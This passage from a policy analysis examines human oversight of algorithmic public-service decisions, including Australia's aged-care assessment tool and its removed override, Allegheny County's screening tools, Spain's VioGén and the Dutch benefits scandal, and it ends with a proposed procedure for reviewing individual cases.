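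The agency also has to decide who can put someone in the category. VioGén assigns the special-relevance flag automatically, and the rules mention no way for officers to add it. An officer who fears a killing can raise the risk level, but that may not trigger the alert to the judge. Letting officers add the flag with a written reason, just as they can raise the level, would be safer. The woman should also be able to ask for the flag, since she may know something that the form doesn't cover.

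VioGén-2 deliberately slows the closing of cases that have had the special-relevance flag in the past year. The police must supervise such a case for at least three months before closing it, and they can extend this period twice, to nine months in total. They interview the woman and, after the first three months, normally contact the man to judge whether he is still a threat. They can close the case only if a reassessment shows low risk. If the flag disappears earlier, a record of it stays on the file for the next officer to see.

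The length of this period largely determines the workload. If 1,000 cases a month entered supervision, the police would have 3,000 under supervision at any time if each stayed for three months, and 9,000 if each stayed for nine. On 31 October 2025, they were actually supervising 6,291 cases of all types.

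## A way out when the result does not fit the person: aged care in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, staff who assess older Australians for home care have entered their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire whose algorithms set how much care the government will fund and how urgently the person needs it. Staff cannot change the result in either direction, whereas Spanish police can raise a risk level that they think is too low. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended letting people overrule the IAT's results. The government prefers a narrower route for exceptional cases.

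### From answers to a funding class and a priority

The IAT controls entry to Support at Home, the main government program for older people who need help to keep living at home. A trained assessor visits or phones the person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national auditor (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it applies fixed rules and does not learn from past cases. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the rules are based on experts' estimates of how much support someone with particular answers would need.

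EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that one algorithm turns the answers into a funding class and another turns them into a priority category. When the program began, its eight ongoing classes were worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. The four priority categories run from urgent to standard. A mistake in either result can do harm, because even someone with a generous funding class may wait many months for any care if their priority is low.

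An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) says that clinical delegates can approve a person for every class and level, and covers how delegates request corrections. But a delegate who thinks the class is wrong has no legal power to choose another. The European guidelines on solely automated decisions require a reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, so a delegate's approval would probably not count as meaningful human involvement under them.

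The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) quotes Sam Rae, the aged care minister, as saying that there had "always been human oversight", because a person carries out every assessment and a standardised process then handles the data. But collecting the data is different from checking the result. The assessor may be the only person who has both met the applicant and seen the output, and the law gives the assessor no way to act when the output does not fit the applicant.

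### The override that disappeared

Early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. On 14 October 2025, 18 days before the launch, an official sent colleagues an email headed "Dot points on override" and marked it as highly important, so the decision seems to have still needed explaining. The email appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. The department also replaced its guide for assessors with a new manual that month.

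Officials later told a Senate hearing that they had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. According to Open Forum, the government went against expert advice.

Complaints soon followed. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes people in their nineties who learned that they could wait a year for care, and a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports that by April assessors said the tool "handcuffs" their judgement. By then, hundreds of older people had also said they had been downgraded. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight.

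Such cases cannot show how often the tool is wrong. Someone has to wait longest in any queue, and a person able to override the tool might have given the man in Melbourne the same priority. But if his assessor had thought he could not wait ten months, the assessor could only have rechecked the answers.

### What assessors can still change

Assessors can correct the information that goes into the tool. If an assessor recorded that a woman can shower alone and her daughter explains that her mother has fallen twice in the shower, the assessor can change the answer, and the algorithm may produce a different class. The government made such corrections easier in June 2026. They are a sensible remedy for data-entry errors, but they don't help people whose answers are all accurate and whose class is still too low.

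They also put assessors in an awkward position. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan accused the department of having "missed the point" by blaming assessors for inappropriate results. An assessor who can change only the answers may be tempted to exaggerate them until the tool produces the class the person seems to need. The person then gets suitable care, but their file contains false information. The false answers would also make the algorithm appear to have worked well, whereas an override with a written reason would have recorded the problem.

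Assessors have more freedom over some separate pathways. One is the end-of-life pathway, which gives extra funding for a few months to people whom a clinician expects to die within about three months. But someone with motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the body, may lose the ability to walk or swallow long before they qualify.

A person whose condition worsens can also seek a new assessment. The Aged Care Rules 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) have a section on "significant changes in circumstances" that relates to reassessments. A new assessment is little help if the original result was wrong and the person's circumstances haven't changed, because the same answers will lead to the same class.

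### Why 132 successful reviews do not give an error rate

People who disagree with a result can ask the department to review it. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement by opposition MP David Batt, they made 989 such requests in the tool's first five months, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year. The monthly average rose about fourteenfold, from 14 to 198. Politicians have described the increase as fivefold or nearly sixfold, which compares the five-month total with the full-year total.

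The increase does not mean that results became 14 times worse. The number of assessments may have grown, and news coverage probably encouraged people to complain. Removing human discretion could also have increased requests by itself. Under the previous program, staff who thought someone needed more care could approve a higher level straight away, so the disagreement never became a formal review.

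Liao gives the outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finalised by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---:|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not reported | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Of the 224 decisions the department affirmed or changed, it changed 132, or 59%. This is not a measure of how often the tool fails overall, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to ask for a review, as with British disability benefit appeals.

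Some of the 132 changes may have been made because the algorithm produced a poor result from accurate answers, and others because the assessor made a mistake or the family supplied new evidence. The 92 affirmed decisions may also include bad results. If reviewers can only check the answers and run the algorithm again, they will affirm a bad result whenever the answers are accurate.

Withdrawals are the most common outcome and the hardest to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn after a new assessment gave them what they needed, and others may have given up, gone into a nursing home or died. The department could find out by asking for a reason with each withdrawal.

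The available numbers are consistent with a very wide range of error rates. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year. If assessments ran at that pace during the first five months, about 208,000 were done, and the 132 changed decisions amount to about one in 1,600. A 59% error rate would mean about 123,000 wrong results. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

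An Open Forum article gives a theoretical reason to expect errors. The IAT combines 11 validated tools, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. If each tool were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. The other 43% would not necessarily get the wrong class, since one mistaken answer may be too minor to matter and two mistakes can cancel out. More worryingly, the article says that no study has examined how well the combined assessment predicts the services people later use or what happens to them.

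A random audit with blind review could give a much better estimate. Since experts also disagree with one another, two clinicians would have to classify each person independently. If they disagreed with each other in 15% of cases and with the tool in 16%, the tool would be about as reliable as another clinician. If they instead disagreed with the tool in 35% of cases, the department would have a serious problem.

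### Whether anyone trialled the tool

The government's opponents say nobody tested the algorithm before it began making decisions. The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* says officials confirmed at a Senate hearing that the current algorithm had not gone through any live trial or testing. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department cites 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and says more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the classification algorithm.

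Both accounts can be true because they concern different parts of the system. A trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and whether two assessors record the same answers for the same person, but not whether an algorithm written or revised later gives that person enough funding. The Ombudsman similarly objects that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

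The 200,000 assessments may be better evidence, depending on how the department used them. It could have run the algorithm on some of the old answers and compared the results with the levels that staff had chosen. But if it used all the assessments to adjust the algorithm, none were left for an independent test. The comparison would also have been difficult because the old program had four levels of care and the new one has eight classes.

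None of this tested the system without an override. A trial in which staff can correct bad results measures how well the algorithm and its users perform together, which may be much better than the algorithm performs alone. The department removed the override just before the launch, when it would have mattered most as a safeguard in the first months. The Ombudsman found that the rollout had involved no meaningful risk assessment.

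The dispute would be easier to settle if outsiders could run the algorithm. The Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box". It also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. One was to publish business rules and algorithms, explain decisions in plain language and offer a way to seek review. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

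### Three repairs

The government has created one exception and passed a law for another, and the Ombudsman has recommended a general override. The table compares them.

| Repair | Who can start it | Who decides | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent priority for motor neurone disease, announced June 2026 | A person with the diagnosis | A fixed rule | People with other illnesses that progress quickly |
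| Exceptional-case route, due January 2027 | The assessor or clinical delegate | A delegate in the department | People who get a wrong result although the tool suits their condition |
| General override, recommended October 2026 | The assessment delegate | The same delegate | People whose delegate wrongly accepts the result |

#### A rule for one disease

The IAT repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed care. It records a person's condition at the time of the assessment, but someone with the disease who can walk in March may need a wheelchair and a hoist by September. MND Australia, the national patient organisation for the disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central issue, the algorithm. On 3 June, the government announced a priority pathway for people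 with the disease.

This is a well-defined special-needs category. Staff need no discretion to apply it, and it will seldom favour someone who could safely have waited. But it is very narrow, since only a few thousand Australians have the disease at any time, and other rare brain diseases and some cancers can progress as quickly. The rule also cannot help people who have symptoms but no diagnosis yet, and it changes how soon someone gets care but not necessarily how much. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, called the announcement a confession, not a reform. She has a point, because the failure came from judging urgency by people's current condition, which also affects people with other diseases.

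#### A route for cases the tool cannot assess

In the middle of the year, the government announced a broader route for complex cases. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026), a July news item from a software company, reports that clinical delegates would refer such cases to the department, which was still working out the details. Parliament passed the necessary law in October, and the route is due to open on 11 January 2027. A delegate in the department will be able to accept an assessor's advice that the IAT is unsuitable for a person, which allows what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach".

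Rae said that escalation and override are "importantly different", though he considers the government's approach consistent with the Ombudsman's. The main difference is that an assessor can override a result by showing that it is wrong for the person, whereas escalation seems to require showing that the person's complex conditions make the tool itself unsuitable. Arthritis and mild memory loss are not unusual, so the tool would presumably count as suitable for a woman with both, even if its rules badly underestimate how much help people with that combination need.

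A case also reaches the department only if the assessor sees a problem and has time to write a referral. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people navigate the system, called the plan "a sensible approach" but wants independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people can appeal. Letting the older person or an advocate request escalation would be a simple improvement.

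Moving the decision to the department has advantages. The organisations that carry out assessments work under contract, and a small central team is more likely than hundreds of separate delegates to treat similar cases alike. But the team could cause delays. If assessors referred 1% of half a million assessments a year, the department would have to decide 5,000 cases, or about 20 every working day. People would wait for these decisions as well as for care. The department could reduce the harm by letting the algorithm's result take effect immediately and making any correction later, so that nobody loses their place in the queue by asking for a review.

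#### A general override

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The government accepted six of the report's ten recommendations, and Rae said the department had accepted the others at least in principle.

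Ruston had already introduced a bill with a similar purpose. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output when their clinical judgement shows an error, and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. It would also give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. This right matters because an override at the time of assessment does not help people who already have a wrong result. The bill passed the Senate with support from several smaller parties, but Aged Care Insite (2026) reports that the government moved to shut down debate on it.

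In November a Senate committee took the same side in an interim report, calling for immediate changes to the law to let human assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays, drives up costs and pushes older people into hospital before they get the support they need. The report presumably comes from the Senate's inquiry into Support at Home. MinterEllison's *New aged care reforms three months in review* (2026) says that inquiry covers the program's effects on hospitals and was due to report on 24 November.

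An override would solve only part of that problem, because people also wait when the government funds too few places. It released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 this financial year. If a delegate raises one person's priority, that person gets care sooner, but somebody else waits longer unless the government funds another place.

### The government's case

The department's main argument against a general override is that, given this shortage, standard rules are a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. If delegates raised 20% of results in one region and 2% in another, the help an applicant gets could depend as much on where they live as on their health.

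Cost is also a reasonable concern. The average step between two neighbouring classes was about $9,600 a year when the program began. Raising 10,000 people by one class would cost about $96 million a year, enough to fund care for about 3,200 people at $30,000 each. If delegates used an override only to raise people's classes, they would favour the people they had met over those still waiting for an assessment.

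But consistent results are only fair if the rules are sound. If the algorithm underestimates the needs of everyone with dementia, its results are consistent but unfair. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may systematically allocate less funding than experts would, especially to people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. Rae said that the tool delivers fairer, faster and more accurate results than the old system. Without a study comparing its results with expert judgement or later outcomes, the claim of greater accuracy has little support.

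The claim about speed is stronger. Rae said that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months. This exaggerates the improvement because it compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits before. ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting in October 2025, the month before the IAT took over, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. That average is not directly comparable with Rae's median, because a few very long waits can raise an average well above the median, but the two figures suggest that waits have become shorter.

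It is less clear that an override would undo this progress, because it would add work only after the assessment and only when a delegate disputes the result. If 5% of half a million assessments a year each took a delegate an extra hour, the total would be 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff. Rae also said that people with urgent priority were getting care in under a month and those with high priority in just over a month. These figures cover people the algorithm put near the front of the queue, but the dispute is mostly about people it put further back.

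The government's concerns are better reasons to control an override than to prohibit one. The department could require delegates to give written reasons, have a second clinician check a random sample, and compare how often each organisation used the power. The records would also show where the algorithm was failing. If delegates changed 1% of results, mostly for people with rare conditions, a narrow route for exceptional cases would probably be enough. If they changed 20%, no such route could handle all the referrals, and the department would need to rebuild the algorithm.

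An override is most useful now, while nobody knows the error rate. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027. Until then, a temporary override would protect people from some of the worst results and give the reviewers thousands of documented disagreements to study.

### An alternative assessment in Allegheny County

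An agency can also offer a second standard assessment to people who do not fit the first one. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does this for homeless people who need supported housing. Since August 2020, the county has used the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) to decide who gets priority. The AHA uses a statistical model and public records to estimate the risk that someone will go to jail, enter a psychiatric hospital or make frequent emergency-room visits within a year.

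The model works poorly for people the county has little information about. A man who moved from Ohio last month may be seriously ill but have no local hospital records, so his score could be misleadingly low. Where the data are too poor, staff use an alternative assessment, Alt-AHA, which relies on a survey. The survey avoids one objection to a general override, because everyone assessed this way answers the same questions. The decision to use it is also fairly objective, since staff can see that someone has few records without judging whether the score is right.

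*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened when the county replaced an older questionnaire with the AHA. The questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher risk scores than Black clients, and white clients had received housing services at a higher rate. The AHA's scores were similar across racial groups, and staff decisions followed the scores more closely than before. But the researchers found no evidence that the gap in services had narrowed.

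The researchers attribute this partly to Alt-AHA and partly to group differences in factors that affect eligibility, such as chronic homelessness and military service. One of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, also led the development of the AHA, so there is reason for some caution about their finding that the cause lies outside the main model. The explanation is still plausible, because a small second route can make a noticeable difference.

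Suppose two groups of 500 people apply for housing, and the main tool gives high priority to 20% of each. The alternative gives high priority to 50% of those who take it. If 100 people from one group and 50 from the other use the alternative, 130 people in the first group get high priority and 115 in the second, even though each assessment treats the two groups identically. This gap might be fair if the main tool fits the first group less well, but it would be unfair if staff were simply quicker to offer that group the alternative.

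Australia's new route carries a greater risk of this kind because it depends on an assessor's opinion that the tool is unsuitable. An assessor may recognise a complex case more easily when the applicant's daughter is a nurse and can explain it than when the applicant lives alone and speaks little English. The department should record who asks for escalation, whom assessors refer and whose results change, broken down by region, language and Indigenous status. It will need the same information about people who keep the algorithm's result, since a low referral rate could mean either that the tool suits a group or that nobody is speaking up for them.

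## Making individual assessment a real check

The power to override an output protects people only if reviewers notice that the output is wrong and feel able to change it. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from another Allegheny County tool, which scores calls to the county's child-welfare hotline.

### Allegheny's hotline score

The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It covers reports of possible neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, which make up about four-fifths of all reports. It doesn't cover reports of physical or sexual abuse, because state law requires an investigation of every one. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the risk that a judge will remove a child from the home within two years. A call screener considers the score alongside the caller's account and the family's records and recommends whether to investigate,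 and a supervisor decides. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

In the tool's first version, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory". An older county web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that staff must investigate such calls, but supervisors could waive the investigation and often did. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed only 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018.

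Under the revised rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 triggers a "high-risk protocol" if the household includes a child under 16. The screener sees this label instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. A "low-risk protocol" preselects dismissal if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both and regularly do. Mistakes under the low-risk protocol are harder to find, because nobody investigates the family after a dismissal.

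### Calls with the wrong score

Soon after the launch, a software fault accidentally tested the county's reviewers. Some database queries returned zeros where a family had a record, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the ones displayed. They studied 11,802 calls in which staff were free to decide.

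Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. They were somewhat less likely to follow a wrong flag, even though dismissing the call required a supervisor's approval, but they still investigated most of these families. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 could still have serious problems.

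Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The findings of the investigations support these choices, since investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the investigated calls with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in the same range. When a call should have been mandatory, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw.

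Staff didn't ignore the tool completely. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that the model would have rated mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Without this increase, the results could mean that staff ignored the score, since a screener who never looked at it would also seem to correct its errors. Staff seem to have used the score while still forming a view from the records, which contained the information that the faulty queries had missed.

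De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and wonder whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff, who investigated more calls overall. An agency can therefore lose some of its ability to catch errors as experienced staff leave, even if the procedure stays the same.

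Correcting individual cases also did not expose the fault quickly. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). A screener who found an extensive history behind a low score could investigate that family, but the same error could recur in the next call. Someone needed to collect the cases where screeners disagreed with the score and look for a common cause.

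### What staff changed about racial disparities

A second Allegheny study, published in 2022, compared the decisions staff made with those the tool would have made alone. The researchers repeated the analysis when the county sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the new results for August 2016 to May 2018.

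| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap in investigation rates was much smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been if the tool's score alone had determined who was investigated. This is partly because staff investigated fewer children overall, roughly 47% compared with 58% under the hypothetical tool-only rule. But the gap was also smaller in relative terms. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated when staff decided, and would have been 36% more likely under the tool-only rule.

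In the study, the gap was almost the same before and after the tool was introduced, so the study does not show that introducing it reduced the gap. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists two later evaluations with more favourable results. They estimated that the tool and related changes had closed 32% and 46% of the gap in investigations, but only the second estimate was statistically significant. Both rely on comparisons over several years, when the county was also changing other policies.

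The corrected data reversed another result. The original paper found that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the new analysis, staff were slightly more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. "Accuracy" here means agreement with later removals from home, but staff were deciding whether the report in front of them called for an investigation, not trying to predict removals. The investigation could itself lead to a removal.

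### Reviewers who don't know what to check

Hotline staff in Allegheny could look up the family's history, but reviewers in the Netherlands were in a worse position. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials got no information about why an application had scored high.

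An official in that position knows that something may be wrong with an application, but not what. If the score is high because the applicant is not Dutch, the official can't find this out and discount it. A missing signature or a small mistake in the declared hours could then look like the problem the model had found. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay the full benefit because of minor errors. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

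Better-informed reviewers could not have prevented all of this. The authority also pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency, and its strict reading of the law turned small mistakes into huge debts. But the model made some parents more likely than others to face that treatment, and the manual review was the step where someone could have questioned its selections.

DWP's staff don't know why a request has reached them either, but some requests are picked at random, so they have no particular reason to suspect the person. The Dutch officials were led to suspect people but weren't given the information they needed to test that suspicion, which is worse than either blind review or full disclosure.

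### Experiments on reviewers

People in laboratory studies generally do worse at checking outputs than the Allegheny staff did. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to read short descriptions of criminal defendants and predict whether they would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging when it was accurate. Seeing the predictions also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. In a 2021 follow-up, Green and Chen found that participants who saw a risk score gave risk more weight in their decisions, which suggests that a score can change reviewers' priorities as well as their beliefs.

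These participants were not judges and had no information beyond what the algorithm had, so they had little chance of improving on it. But automated suggestions can also mislead professionals. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

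Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people in total. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that conflicted with the prediction. They did not follow the algorithm's predictions more than the expert's. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people can also defer too much to a human expert.

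In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the childcare-benefits scandal, which had just happened, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade, and a single test of reviewers soon after a scandal would give too favourable a result.

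#### A trial with real calls

The most useful recent experiment was in a Colorado child-protection agency, where *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a tool similar to Allegheny's on 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. The experiment randomized whether the team could see a family's risk score. Teams with access read the caller's allegation aloud before anyone checked the score, and members could ignore the score.

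Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell slightly, a change that only just reached statistical significance. The teams became better at choosing which families to investigate at a given score, but did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. This may be because, judging by their notes, teams with the score available more often discussed the other children in the household, who had custody and what had changed since the last report.

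The social workers always knew the current allegation, which the model did not use. This probably helps explain why they did better than the participants in many laboratory studies. If a model already uses everything in the file, a reviewer who reads only the file has much less to add.

Grimon and Mills also used the results to estimate the effect of a rule like Allegheny's, which would make investigation the default at the highest scores. Among families with a score of 20 whom teams without the tool chose not to investigate, children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the score, it was 0.1 above. Such a rule might therefore have helped social workers without the tool, but it would add little for those who already consider the score.

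The trial compared people who were given a score with people who weren't. It did not compare reviewers with full automation, which the law ruled out, and the researchers did not give anyone a deliberately wrong score. The results suggest that a score can improve human judgement, but they don't show how many errors an agency's reviewers would catch.

Scores can also have little effect. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions at another Colorado agency, in Douglas County. Staff there seldom followed the tool, but the study found no principled resistance to it. An agency can only find out whether such staff are right not to follow the tool by checking what happened to the families afterwards.

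### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from this kind of research. Of the 41 policies he reviewed, 20 restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can satisfy them by adding an official. If that official can't reliably catch errors, the policy lets the agency use a system it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and shifts the blame for bad results to the official.

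Allegheny shows how the first of these can happen. When the Associated Press asked about the tool's racial disparities, officials replied that social workers could always override it and called the research "hypothetical". The reply was fair in that staff had reduced the disparity. But it also meant the county was relying on its staff to correct a known weakness in the tool, so the weakness did less to undermine the county's defence of it. A county with newer or busier staff could give the same reply with much less justification.

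The field studies are evidence against the broader claim that people can't do this work. Screeners in Allegheny responded to information that the displayed score did not reflect, and social workers in Colorado made better decisions with a score than without one. Both groups had access to the underlying records, time to look at them and permission to disagree. Many of the policies Green criticises do not guarantee any of these conditions.

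Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before it begins. He doesn't want agencies simply to remove the human, but he thinks they should not use a system that violates fundamental rights, even with a reviewer. Requiring evidence that oversight works is reasonable even if he is too pessimistic about reviewers, because an agency that relies on its staff to catch errors should know roughly how many they catch.

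Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

### A procedure for reviewing one case

Suppose a system wrongly matches a woman with another person of the same name, and a model recommends stopping her benefit because she appears to have undeclared earnings. The following procedure gives the reviewer a good chance of noticing the mistake.

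#### Judge first, then look

The reviewer first sees the claim, the supporting documents and any earlier correspondence, but not the model's score or recommendation. They record a provisional decision and how confident they are in it. The software then shows the model's output, and the reviewer makes a final decision. The agency keeps a record of both the provisional and final decisions.

When a blind review is followed by an ordinary one, the score can't influence the first judgement but can still inform the second. The Colorado teams followed a looser version when they heard the allegation before checking the score. The agency should also mix in low-scoring cases, as DWP does.

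The two records also show how the output influences the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer changes their mind in 60 cases after seeing the output. If a later check finds that 45 of the changes were improvements, the model is helping that reviewer. If only 20 were improvements, the reviewer is giving up good judgements too easily. An agency that records only the final decision can't tell which is happening.

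#### Show the reasons and the records behind them

The woman's documents look fine, so the reviewer provisionally decides to continue the benefit. The software then shows its recommendation to stop it. A score alone would leave the reviewer wondering what they had missed, as the Dutch officials did. An explanation such as "undeclared earnings of £1,400 a month" is more useful, but it could persuade the reviewer to drop their correct first judgement. They need to see the payroll record itself, which has a different date of birth from hers.

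Explanations therefore need links to the source data. Allegheny's tool showed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed the inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. It would help to show when the system last updated each item and to mark missing information as missing, because staff could mistake a zero for a real value.

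#### Allow enough time

The reviewer now has to open the payroll record, compare the two people and perhaps call the employer. In Colorado, about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, and the tool's benefits appeared almost entirely in these and other complex cases. The extra time may not have caused the improvement, since teams spend longer on difficult families, but a reviewer with two minutes could not have had most of those discussions.

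A minimum time for each case stops the fastest approvals, but reviewers can easily get around it. If the software disables the approval button for five minutes, a reviewer with a large backlog can open four cases at once. A limit on daily caseload works better. At 15 minutes a case, 25 cases take six and a quarter hours, which leaves some time for phone calls and difficult claims. The agency can also log whether reviewers open the source records, but only as a warning sign, because a reviewer may open a record without reading it.

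#### Make disagreement safe

A reviewer who finds the mismatch must still be willing to act on it. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be right. In 2022 interviews summarised by the county, Kawakami and colleagues found that some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it involved. Staff also did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different information to work out what affected the score.

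Reviewers should have to write a short reason whether they agree with the system or override it, so that agreeing is not the easier option. Managers should not set targets for overrides or count them in appraisals. If a reviewer had good grounds for an override that later proves wrong, the agency should treat it like a reasonable mistake in agreeing with the system.

Someone should also read the reviewers' reasons as a batch every week or two. If three reviewers report payroll records that belong to other people, the agency's matching software is probably faulty, and the agency can search for every affected claim. In Allegheny, regularly searching for calls where staff had found a history that the score ignored might have exposed the false zeros much earlier.

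#### Use a second reviewer for severe outcomes

If the first reviewer decides to stop the woman's only income, a second person should assess the case before the decision takes effect. The second reviewer should record a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. If the two disagree, a third person can decide.

Severe results should require a second review, even when the first reviewer agrees with the system. Allegheny's original rule required a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with a very high score, but not to investigate it. That rule protects children from a hasty dismissal, but it also makes following the tool's recommendation easier than overriding it. If a benefits agency required approval only for overrides, then whenever the system recommended stopping someone's income, stopping it would be easier than continuing it.

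Two reviewers catch more errors than one only if they miss different ones. If each notices 35% of wrong outputs and their misses are independent, at least one will notice about 58%. If both miss the same hard cases, the figure stays at 35%. People with the same training and the same file will probably miss mostly the same errors, so it helps if the second reviewer speaks to the claimant or has different expertise.

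### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Even a careful procedure can fail in a busy office, so an agency can test its reviewers by giving them some outputs it knows are wrong. It should use closed cases for which it has established the correct answer, changed enough that nobody recognises them. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial with wrong scores would not be ethically feasible in child protection. The same caution applies here, so the agency must keep test cases away from real payments and investigations, and urgent services should run the test as a separate exercise.

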